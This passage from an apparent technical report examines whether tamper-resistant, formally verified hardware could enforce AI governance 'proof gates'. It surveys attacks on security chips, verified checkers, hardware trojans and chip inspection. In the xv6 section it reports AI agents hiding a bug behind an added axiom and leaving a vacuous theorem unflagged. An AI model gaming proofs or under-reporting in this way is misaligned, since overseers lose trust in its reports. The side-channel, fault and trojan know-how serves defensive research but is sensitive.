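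A certificate may also cover only part of a product. The 4758 was the first commercial device to reach the highest level, and it had a formally verified operating system. Anderson's group at Cambridge tried for five years to break its hardware and failed. But Anderson and Mike Bond found that a series of permitted commands to its banking software would reveal its keys. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, turned this into a practical attack that collected its data in one ten-minute session. In *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, the Cambridge researchers attribute the attack solely to faults in the specification. A proof that the software met that specification would therefore not have prevented the attack.

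Evaluators can also miss a flaw in the part they do examine. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that one calculation in Infineon's cryptographic library took slightly different times depending on a secret number. By measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, Roche collected enough data to recover a signing key and clone a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to websites. The YubiHSM 2, a small security module, had the same flaw, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*.

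The flaw had survived 14 years and about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would be less than 2% (0.95^80). Most likely the evaluators shared a blind spot, so the 80 certificates were much weaker evidence of security than 80 independent searches would have been. Manufacturers also choose their evaluators, and Anderson thinks a sensible manufacturer will pick the most lenient laboratory.

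### The attack record

| Device and year | Who broke it | Equipment and time | Access needed | How long the flaw lasted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 security module, 2001 | Clayton and Bond | Circuit board for about $1,000; ten minutes of access and about two days of computing | An insider at the bank | Unknown; largely inherited from older devices | Software update |
| Actel ProASIC3 encrypted chip, 2009 | Sergei Skorobogatov | Light sensor sold to amateur astronomers; time unknown | Physical | Up to eight years after design work | New hardware |
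| Infineon SLE66 security chip, 2010 | Christopher Tarnovsky | Microscope for about $70,000; six to nine months | Physical | Infineon already knew such attacks were possible | New hardware |
| ROCA: keys made by Infineon chips, 2017 | Matúš Nemec and colleagues | $20,000 to $40,000 of computing for a common type of key | None; the public key is enough | At least five years | Software update and new keys |
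| SafeNet ProtectServer security module, 2019 | Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune | Unknown | The module's software interface | Unknown | Firmware update |
| EUCLEAK: Infineon security chips, 2024 | Roche | Equipment for €10,000 to €40,000; two years of research, then minutes of access and a day of computing | Physical | 14 years | New library; YubiKeys already sold stay vulnerable |
| Xbox One console, 2026 | Markus Gaasedelen | Purpose-built tools; cost unknown | Physical | Over 12 years | None possible |

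The range for EUCLEAK reflects two sets of equipment. Roche used an expensive oscilloscope on the YubiKey but was confident that the €10,000 set would have been enough.

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The customer encrypts the configuration file so that rivals can't copy the design. Skorobogatov recovered the encryption keys from faint light that the chip gave off while working. Anderson, who had advised on the chip's design in 2001, found this embarrassing because the team had built in defences against every attack it knew about.

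### Breaking one chip or all of them

Tarnovsky needed a microscope that sold for about $70,000, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reports that the work took six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports about nine. Infineon told reporters that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". The Trusted Computing Group, which sets standards for such chips, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible given enough time, skill and money.

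Those replies are reasonable for a stolen laptop but less so for an owner with a building full of chips. Tarnovsky believed the method would work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design. If working out an attack costs *F* and repeating it on each chip costs *c*, breaking *N* chips costs

*F* + *cN*,

or *F*/*N* + *c* for each chip. Anderson reports that Chinese laboratories will reconstruct a chip's circuits for about 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $3 each. An AI chip has vastly more gates, but an attacker may need to understand only the ones that guard the keys. For anyone who wants thousands of chips, the real obstacle is *c*.

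The design of the keys strongly affects *c*. Satellite television cards often shared a secret key, so pirates who broke one card could sell counterfeits in bulk. Each bank card has its own key, so breaking one exposes only one account. ROCA falls between these cases. All the affected chips shared a flaw that could be exploited without touching them, but each of the common 2,048-bit keys took a separate calculation costing tens of thousands of dollars. Estonia still had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

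The Xbox One is the closest of these devices to a proof gate, because it sits in its owner's home and is supposed to run only software Microsoft has signed. Gaasedelen disturbed the first code the processor runs and could then load unsigned software at every level. Microsoft can't patch that code because it is part of the silicon, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). A proof check would be equally useless if somebody could make the processor skip it. The attack works only on the original version of the console and isn't practical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. That suggests *c* is high for a hobbyist, but a company with technicians and identical machines might carry out the attack more cheaply.

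### Secrecy and falling costs

Manufacturers often keep their designs secret to make attacks harder. This slowed Roche, who spent a large part of two years' work understanding Infineon's library. But Anderson writes that almost none of the real attacks on smartcards relied on inside information, and most began with a card bought in a shop. Disclosing a design can also work out well. A Microsoft engineer publicly explained the Xbox One's defences in 2019 (Pure Xbox, 2026), and the console remained unbroken for about seven more years. IBM openly documented the 4758's software, which helped the Cambridge researchers find its flaws and helped IBM fix them.

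Petrie and Aarne count four products at the highest FIPS level, none of them publicly broken, and note that their makers have published little about how they work. This secrecy may be one reason the best current devices look so strong, and rival governments are unlikely to accept it. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably break even the best enclosures, but they can't estimate what breaking each device would cost.

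Attacks have generally become cheaper. In 2007 Anderson thought that breaking a good smartcard might take a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2020 he expected the cost of cloning one to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to thousands. Physics laboratories rent out tools for cutting and rewiring chips at about $100 an hour. NinjaLab, Roche's company, needed about ten hours with a Google security key in 2021 and only minutes with a YubiKey in 2024, although the two contain different chips. In 2025 the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks extracted keys from server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Publishing an attack also helps others to repeat it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a client asked the security firm NCC Group to reproduce EUCLEAK within months of its release.

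There is less evidence about how AI affects these attacks. Fatemeh Ganji and colleagues used machine learning to predict the responses of some PUFs, which are supposed to be unpredictable. None of the attacks in the table is known to have depended on AI. But the 4758 and the SafeNet module failed because of software flaws, and AI systems are now strongest at finding those, as the bugs they found in Lean's kernel show. AI would probably also shorten research like Roche's. It should therefore reduce *F* more than *c*, because somebody still has to open each device and place the instruments.

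### Proving that every attack is detected

Tegmark and Omohundro go well beyond certification and ask for a proof that a device will detect "every physically possible attack", using sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would govern when the device warns other devices and when it erases its secrets. They recognise that this needs formal models of the hardware, the attacker's abilities, and which outcomes are acceptable.

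A proof has to cover a defined set of attacks, *A*. For each attack *a* in that set, the theorem would need to show that

*t*(detect, *a*) + *t*(erase) < *t*(reach, *a*),

meaning that the device notices the attack and finishes erasing its keys before the attacker reaches them. If detection takes 1 millisecond and erasure takes 10, the enclosure has to delay every attack in *A* by more than 11 milliseconds. Weingart warns that some intrusions are fast enough to disable the erasing circuit before it can act.

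Each of these times depends on physical parts. Anderson reports that the same make of memory chip can pass a test for leftover data one year and fail it the next, because its manufacturer doesn't try to control that property. The model would need guaranteed limits on every such property. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that bounding the errors in a model of a physical device is a central unsolved problem.

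The inequality alone is also too easy to satisfy, since a module that erased its keys as soon as it left the factory would never lose them to a thief. Engineers would also need to prove that the device never erases its keys in normal use, and sometimes the two conditions can't both hold. For example, an aircraft's cargo hold can reach −40 °C, cold enough for memory to retain data without power, and a temperature sensor alone can't distinguish an attacker's cooling from a flight.

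Some attacks leave nothing to detect. Roche only measured emissions that the chip was already producing, so even a perfect intrusion sensor inside the chip would have had no reason to react. Stopping this kind of attack takes a different theorem, that the signals an outsider can measure are the same whatever the key is. If *L*(*k*, *x*) is everything that leaks when the device uses key *k* on input *x*, then

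*L*(*k*, *x*) = *L*(*k′*, *x*)

must hold for all keys *k* and *k′* and every input *x*. Programmers can already prove this for running time, and such a proof would have ruled out the flaw behind EUCLEAK. It is much harder for light and radio emissions, because *L* then depends on the physics of every transistor.

*L* can also include only the signals that somebody has thought of. The ProASIC3 team had no reason to model light in 2001. Nobody can therefore prove that a chip resists every possible attack, but a proof that it resists a published list of attacks, for parts within stated tolerances, would still be worth having, and outsiders could argue about what the list omitted. Current certificates don't offer such a proof.

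### Tamper response as a way to disable the device

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that tamper response makes a new kind of attack possible. An attacker who can't steal a device's keys may settle for making the device erase them, which only requires setting off a sensor. Once somebody pierces the 4758's membrane, the module, in Anderson's words, "becomes a door-stop". A laboratory can tolerate losing a synthesizer this way, but a drone that shut down in flight could hurt people, and a saboteur who triggered the sensors in a data centre might destroy more value than by stealing equipment.

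Accidents can have the same effect. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived. Making the sensors less sensitive would prevent some of these losses, but it would also make intruders harder to detect.

A gentler response is to erase the keys and let an authorised person load new ones. Banks did this with their early modules. They split the master key between two or three people so that nobody could load it alone, but managers often gave all the parts to the visiting engineer to save trouble. In one case, a dishonest engineer had them type the parts into a laptop that was recording every keystroke. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne discuss permanent destruction instead, because an owner who openly abandons an agreement could otherwise get the chips working again. Destruction leaves no recovery procedure to exploit, but every false alarm then means replacing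 the chip.

### Guarded sites and short-lived keys

Attackers in the table could usually work undisturbed, often on devices they had bought themselves. A data centre with cameras, seals and inspectors gives them much less freedom. Petrie and Aarne argue that even imperfect seals would make it hard to tamper with a large share of the chips unnoticed. Suppose an owner has tampered with 5,000 of 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 60 at random. They will find at least one altered chip with probability

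1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%,

if they always recognise tampering when they see it. If the owner has altered only 50 chips, the chance falls to 3%. Inspection is therefore much better at preventing a secret training run on thousands of chips than at protecting a key that all the chips share.

How far guards can substitute for tamper resistance depends on who employs them. Anderson expects cloud companies to replace security modules with cheaper chips because they already guard their buildings, which is sensible when the threat is an outsider. Under an agreement to restrict AI, the guards would have to answer to someone other than the chips' owner, and the chips would still need protection that the ordinary market has little reason to pay for.

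Replacing keys frequently also limits the damage. Roche's calculation took about a day, so a key that expired after an hour would have been worthless by the time it was recovered. But Roche thought better software could bring the calculation below an hour. A device also usually needs a longer-lasting key to show that it is entitled to the next short-lived one, and an attacker would aim for that key instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each chip regularly send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that go silent. That would expose an owner who disconnects a chip to work on it, but it might not reveal someone measuring emissions while the chip runs normally.

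## Processors and checkers verified down to the logic gates

A chip that keeps every intruder out can still accept a false proof if its checker has a bug. Engineers can prove a checker correct, as Keel's engineers did, but a compiler can still mistranslate it, and a processor can carry out correct instructions wrongly. A complete proof has to cover every step from the logic, through the checker program, the compiler and the processor, to the circuit description, which is the text from which design software lays out the logic gates.

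### How the layers join

Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, built such a chain for Silver, a simple 32-bit processor that they designed. They wrote the software in the CakeML language, whose verified compiler VeriPhy also uses. One of their examples counts the words in a text, and its proof joins three theorems:

1. The program always finishes, and its output is the correct count.
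2. Anything the compiled machine code does, the original program could also have done, except that the machine code may stop early if memory runs out.
3. For every number of instructions *k* there is a number of clock cycles *m* such that the circuit after *m* cycles holds the same data as Silver's formal definition prescribes after *k* instructions.

The first two theorems use the same definition of the CakeML language, and the last two use the same definition of Silver's instructions. They therefore combine into a single theorem that the circuit, with this program in its memory, outputs the correct count or part of it, and outputs all of it if it reports success. Neither definition appears in the combined theorem, so people need to trust only the program's specification, the meaning of the circuit language, and the proof checker that the team used.

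Joining the layers also exposed mistakes. Lööw and colleagues discovered that some of the compiler theorem's assumptions about the machine it runs on contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had been true but established nothing about a real machine. Their first programs on Silver then failed at startup because the memory layout was slightly wrong. The theorem allowed this failure because the startup checks reported it as a lack of memory. A proof gate built this way would have to treat every early stop as a refusal.

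The programs the team ran on Silver included a checker for proofs in the OpenTheory format, so a proof checker has already run on a processor verified down to its circuit description. The team implemented Silver on a reconfigurable chip and had to trust the commercial software that configured the chip.

### Proving the checker itself

If a checker has a bug, someone can use it to "prove" that the checker has no bugs. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) concludes that the best remedy is to make the trusted part small enough for people to inspect. For Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro's successor to the Metamath language, that part is the checker's machine code and the statement of the theorem about it. The compiler doesn't need to be trusted, because the theorem is about the bytes it produced.

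*Metamath Zero* (2019) uses a formal description of part of the x86 instruction set to state the theorem that a valid proof must exist if the checker reports success. The theorem allows the checker to fail at any time, even on a valid proof, which makes the theorem easier to prove and suits a gate that blocks by default. Proving the theorem was still a goal in 2019.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues published Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, along with a finished proof that every theorem its machine code prints is true in HOL Light's logic. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they had to assume slightly more than HOL Light's logic can prove, but this is a much smaller worry than a bug in the code.

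### A lightbulb controlled over a network

A lightbulb controller may be the closest thing to a working proof gate. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues proved a single theorem covering the controller's application, device drivers, compiler and processor, which uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The theorem describes the controller's whole history of inputs and outputs. A valid network packet switches the light on or off, and any other packet has no effect, however an attacker constructs it.

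*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) describes how a team started with a prototype made of ordinary parts, then replaced its hardware and software separately and showed that each verified half worked with the other, unverified half. This would also be a sensible way to convert a laboratory machine to verified parts.

Anyone on the network can switch the light, because the specification doesn't restrict who can send the packet. A later system, described in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), changes one bit of its state only in response to authenticated messages, which is enough to operate a garage door. Its theorem covers all the installed software but takes the processor's behaviour as given.

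To turn the lightbulb controller into a proof gate, engineers would have to put a proof checker between the packet and the switch. A checker can run on verified hardware such as Silver, but nobody appears to have combined such a system with the controller.

### Proving that nothing else leaks

A gate that signs its decisions must also keep its signing key secret, and correct output doesn't guarantee that. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) verified small hardware security modules with a framework called Parfait. One module signs certificates, and its 40-line specification lets users load keys and request signatures but not read a key.

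The proof compares the real module with an emulator that has no access to the keys. The emulator can send commands to the specification and must use the responses to reproduce the signal on every output wire at every clock cycle, whatever an attacker sends in. If such an emulator exists, the wires reveal nothing beyond the specification's responses. This rules out leaks through software bugs, error messages and response times. To avoid a timing leak, the signing program computes a signature even when a check fails and then blanks it, so a failure takes as long as a success.

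The signing module consists of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description, most of which describe Ibex, an existing open-source processor. An earlier system, Knox, compared the specification directly with the circuit and could not handle public-key signatures. Parfait connects the two through intermediate levels, such as C and assembly code, which meant that later work took little developer time. A second application took a developer two hours, and so did moving to a different processor, although the computer then needed up to 100 core-hours to verify the signing module.

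Parfait's proof connects its levels partly through a pen-and-paper argument, so it is less unified than Silver's. The proof also covers only digital signals. A module could therefore pass even if its power use or radio emissions varied with a secret, though it would fail if its response time did, as with the Infineon chips that Roche broke.

### How far the cost has fallen

The usual benchmark for verification effort is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proof Gerwin Klein and colleagues published in 2009. The proof covered 8,700 lines of C, and they put the effort at about 20 person-years, 11 on the kernel itself and the rest on tools and methods. Other projects have since required much less effort.

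| Work | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | Kernel of 8,700 lines, verified in C | About 20 person-years |
| Ethernet driver (2025) | One driver, verified by a newcomer to verification | About three person-months |
| xv6 (2026) | Kernel of 6,657 lines, verified as machine code | Two researchers with AI agents, 102 days |
| CompCert (2026) | Existing verified C compiler moved to Lean | AI agents, six weeks |

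The driver figure comes from *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) and the CompCert figure from *CompCert4Lean* (2026). For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) that they spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. Two people working full time for 102 days put in about 0.56 person-years. Per line of code, that is about a fifteenth of the labour spent on seL4 itself, which took 11 person-years.

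The comparison is rough. The seL4 team was inventing its methods, while the xv6 team could build on 17 more years of research. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores and devices that write directly to memory, which the seL4 proof leaves out. But the xv6 proof doesn't rule out one program spying on another, or guarantee that the system keeps making progress.

Maintaining proofs also takes less work than it used to. Recompiling xv6 moves addresses throughout the machine code and breaks many proofs. The team had to repair them 26 times, and the typical repair took an agent 35 minutes. If a device's maker can repair proofs that quickly, it can provide verified updates.

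The agents still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of instructions and found the agents poor at inventing useful abstractions. One agent failed to notice a bug in xv6, altered the code and added an axiom that hid the problem. At one stage the theorem about surviving power cuts was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. People therefore have to read the final statement closely, and for xv6 the statement about what appears on screen depends on 4,627 lines of definitions.

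Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, had AI agents write most of the proofs for a processor that runs instructions out of order to save time, as most fast processors do. Their theorem holds for any program and any number of cores but does not cover the caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). An agent found a mistake in one of the intermediate specifications, and the researchers had to correct an agent's treatment of instructions that read and write memory in one step.

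Working alone with AI agents on consumer subscriptions, Hickey went from an application to a chip design in five weeks (*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, 2026). The proofs don't cover the whole path from application to silicon. In the first version submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean. Agents wrote the rest of the circuit description directly. Automated equivalence checkers, which don't produce Lean proofs, covered some of the links between layers. In August 2026, Hickey found no public tool that could translate circuit descriptions in general into Lean. *Rtl2lean* (2026) proposes one. The chip is due in May 2027.

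Hickey also calculated how much verification had added to the cost, then withdrew the figure the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. The evidence supports a large fall in the cost of proofs, but not a precise estimate for the next project.

### What ones and zeros leave out

All these proofs rely on a model of the machine, and the model can be wrong even about digital behaviour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and two other RISC-V processors and found 35 differences from their model. On a real circuit board, for example, the processor kept running old instructions after a program had overwritten them. The team extended its model to allow this.

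Two correct proofs may also rest on incompatible models. The xv6 proof assumes that one core's writes reach shared memory in order, but Lee and Kang's processor can reorder them. The xv6 theorem would not apply to that processor, even if it had the other features xv6 needs.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited timing differences that the usual model of a processor omits. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime can stay in its cache. An attacker can time later reads to work out what is in the cache, and so learn a secret. The affected processors still computed the right answers, so a theorem like the third one for Silver could have been true of them, since it covers the contents of memory and registers, not timing. Lee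 and Kang's theorem has the same limit, and their processor does run predicted instructions early.

Researchers have since begun to add such leaks to the model. They write down what a processor may reveal through its timing, then prove that it reveals nothing more. Parfait avoids the problem by comparing every clock cycle, but so far it handles only simple processors.

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Because the effect is physical, counting clock cycles doesn't reveal it. The theorems for Silver and xv6 assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. If a checker stores its verdict as a single bit, one flip can turn a refusal into an acceptance, even though the proof of the checker is still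 valid. A physical model of the memory might identify the dangerous access patterns, so that a compiler could provably avoid them, but the model would have to cover each new generation of chips.

An attacker can also cause faults deliberately. Suppose a processor's clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds and its slowest signal takes 8 to arrive. If the attacker lowers the voltage so that this signal takes 30% longer, it arrives after 10.4 nanoseconds, and the circuit may store the old value instead of the new one. The mathematical description of the circuit leaves this fault out because it assumes that every signal arrives in time. Designers can add faults to the description, for example by letting an attacker flip any one bit. They can then prove that the gate still refuses after one flip, but that proof wouldn't cover two.

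### A minimal checker chip

A processor that only checks proofs can be simple enough to avoid some of these problems. Silver runs one instruction at a time and doesn't execute instructions speculatively, so Spectre doesn't affect it. A small checker could also fit in on-chip memory, so it wouldn't need the separate memory modules that Rowhammer exploits.

Silver would probably check proofs fast enough for a gate that acts ten times a second. Lööw and colleagues report that Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two to three seconds, so it was roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times slower. Metamath Zero can check Metamath's entire main library in under 200 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, according to *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026). If the same slowdown applied, Silver would need at most 24 minutes. The library has more than 30,000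 theorems, so the average theorem would take less than 50 milliseconds. A purpose-built chip should be considerably faster than this test version of Silver, though a proof much longer than average could still miss the deadline.

The chip doesn't need much memory either. The proof that Keel checked in the earlier example takes 852 bytes, and Silver's test system accepts inputs of about 5 megabytes. The chip must also store the statements of any general results that proofs may cite, but not the proofs of those results. A thousand statements of 200 bytes each would take 200 kilobytes.

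| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Candle; the OpenTheory checker on Silver | One that is also small and fast, as Metamath Zero is meant to be |
| Compiler | CakeML | Little |
| Processor | Silver | Proved protection against induced faults |
| Connection to a machine | The lightbulb controller | A proof check before the switch |
| Signing key | Parfait's signing module | Proof against leaks through power use and radio emissions |

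Silver's method suits the checker better than Parfait's. Parfait's tool follows a circuit through each command, sometimes for tens of millions of cycles, which is practical because the signing code takes the same path regardless of the key. A checker takes a different path for each proof, and following them all would probably be difficult for the tool. CakeML's compiler and Silver each have a proof that covers every program, so engineers would only need to add a proof of the checker. They could use Parfait to protect a separate part of the chip that holds the key.

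A chip with a proved checker in permanent memory would still need a way for its owners to change the checker's rules for the machine. LSI Logic made a verified processor, the FM9001, in the 1990s, so manufacturing such a chip would not be new. But a proof about the circuit description can't show that the factory made that circuit and added nothing to it.

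## Whether the chip delivered is the chip that was verified

The last of Dickson's five challenges is that a proof describes a design but does not show that the DNA synthesizer on the bench has the same wires and transistors. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need to be backed by intensive, continuous physical inspection. Inspectors would need the full design and permission to take machines apart, which creates its own security risks.

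Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this. Their 2023 paper cites a back door that researchers hid in a chip, and proposes guarding against such tampering with protected factories and a record of where each chip has been since it was made. They also want hardware designed so that available sensors can detect any physical change above a certain size. Inspectors can already partly do this with small, older chips, but not with AI accelerators.

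### From circuit description to finished chip

Design software turns a verified circuit description into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. A factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto silicon. Other companies may package, test and ship the chips. A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change made at any of these steps.

| Stage | How the chip could change | What might catch it |
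|---|---|---|
| Circuit description, including bought-in blocks | A designer or supplier hides extra logic | The proof, if it covers every block |
| Design software | A faulty or malicious tool alters the circuit | An automatic check that the layout matches the description |
| Masks and fabrication | Somebody edits the layout file, or the factory adds or alters parts | Images of the finished chip |
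| Packaging and testing | Somebody adds a second chip, or passes chips without testing them | X-rays, and repeat tests by the buyer |
| Shipping | Somebody swaps in a lookalike | Inspection on arrival |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the danger of trojans on a ten-point scale, based on judgement rather than measurement. A conspiracy of everyone involved scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, because the designer knows best which rare input could set off a trojan unnoticed.

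Formal verification reverses that ranking. If a designer's trojan makes the circuit break its specification, an honest attempt to prove the circuit correct will fail. But the proof cannot catch a trojan added at the factory, because the chip is made after the proof is finished.

### Doping and a hidden capacitor

Factories give silicon its electrical properties by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that changing the type of dopant in a few transistors can fix a logic gate's output at 1, whatever its input, without altering any wire or transistor outline.

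Becker and colleagues applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce any of 2^128 values, but an attacker who knew about the trojan would have to consider only 2^32, about 4.3 billion. A computer testing a billion a second would get through them in about four seconds. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness, and the generator passed its own self-test. If a proof gate chose its signing key with this generator, the attacker could guess the key. In a second design, they altered the power use of two logic gates. The circuit still computed the same results, but its power use now revealed a secret key.

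*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that changes to a chip's dopants can be seen with an electron microscope and with an ion beam. Earlier researchers had thought microscopes would miss them. Checking a whole chip this way would still be expensive.

Tegmark and Omohundro cite a back door that Yang, Hicks and colleagues built into a working processor (*A2*, 2016). It can be as small as one gate. A capacitor collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and in normal use the charge leaks away. A rare pattern of instructions fills the capacitor, which then flips a stored bit and gives the attacker's program full control. Yang and colleagues explain that inspection tends to catch large trojans and testing tends to catch those that are always active, but theirs is neither. A proof about ones and zeros can't rule it out either, because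 the circuit description doesn't include the capacitor. *T-TER* (2019) proposes protecting sensitive wires with tamper-evident routing, so that an attacker can't connect to them unnoticed.

Researchers made all of these trojans. In 2013 Becker and colleagues knew of no real case, which may mean that trojans are rare or that people seldom find them.

### Comparing chips with their design files

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes the best public test of inspection. One team made ten changes to each of four chips, adding four logic cells (small standard blocks, such as a single gate) and replacing six. The other team ground away the back of each chip, photographed it with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the original design file. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres, with smaller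 numbers for newer generations.

| Generation | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and 517 false alarms are few enough for people to check by hand. But all three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. The first team also placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see.

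In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the same pictures. At 28 nm they found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but look identical from the back. Most pair a buffer, which passes its input on, with an inverter, which reverses it. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one identical pair each. Dorschel and colleagues then designed a back door for Ibex, the processor in Parfait's verified signing module. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured the altered chip, and running a program that attempts something forbidden would expose the back door. A trojan that waits for a rare trigger would need more swaps.

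As a remedy, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software to avoid the nine cell types involved, which made the chip only 0.013% larger and changed its timing by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design. This remedy only stops swaps between standard cells. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence exists against a factory that can change anything.

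Their improved detection method also found all 24 of the original replacements. It cut false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91, but at 65 nm flaws in the images raised them from 6 to more than 5,000. The method uses no machine learning and runs on a laptop, while other groups train neural networks to recognise cells. AI can help attackers too. In 2022 Vasudev Gohil and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to defeat several methods of detecting trojans.

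Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a 7 nm contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried this and three attackers probed the results. Even the most heavily optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

Better AI won't make inspection much faster, because Puschner and colleagues spent 23 to 53 hours photographing each chip and only two to five hours analysing the pictures. Their pictures of the 28 nm chip covered just under one square millimetre, while a large AI accelerator has an area of about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph one accelerator, and the original method would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The real figures would probably be worse, since accelerators have much finer features.

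### Inspection without destruction

Examining a chip under an electron microscope makes it unusable, so the buyer installs one that has not been examined this way. Huang (2023) offers a partial solution in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified consumer camera can photograph a chip through its back while the chip is mounted on its circuit board. The package has to leave the back exposed, as many now do.

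The pictures show large features, such as the number and size of memory blocks, but a gate at 28 nm is smaller than a single pixel. Huang would therefore combine the pictures with a self-test. A trojan needs extra circuitry to fake the right answers, and a demanding enough test would require so much of it that the camera could detect it. Huang roughly estimates that a test that keeps track of a few extra bits would be enough at 28 nm. Neither the camera nor the test would reliably reveal a change in doping.

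Infrared inspection is most useful against swapped chips. A photograph taken on arrival could expose a crude substitute in minutes. Huang once opened a batch of memory cards sold under the same brand and capacity and found very different chips inside. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) note in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* that US authorities charged the chip broker VisionTech in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them meant for train brakes, fighter radar and missile controls.

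Some X-ray techniques can map individual transistors without damaging the chip, but they need a particle accelerator the size of a building. Sending the chip there also gives a dishonest courier a chance to swap it.

Engineers can also compare a chip's power use with that of a "golden chip" they know to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, this detects trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chip's size. At a ten-thousandth, the smallest detectable trojan would have 100 transistors in a checker with a million, and 8 million in an accelerator with 80 billion. Thousands of trojans like Yang's would fit within 8 million transistors.

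### How many chips to destroy

If a fraction *p* of the chips are altered and inspectors destroy *n* at random, they will pick at least one altered chip with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* = 1%, they need to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. If *p* = 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, as Puschner and colleagues did with replaced cells at 28 nm, they need twice as many. If the change doesn't show under the microscope, examining more chips doesn't help.

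The chips are affordable, since 300 accelerators at $30,000 each cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of 100,000. But imaging them is impractical, because at the speed above it would take one microscope about 1,000 years. Ten microscopes could image 300 checkers the size of the 28 nm test chip in about 45 days.

Even if all 300 chips are clean, 1,000 altered ones could plausibly remain among 100,000. That might not matter much for an agreement about large training runs, but a single synthesizer that ignores its proof gate may be enough for a catastrophe.

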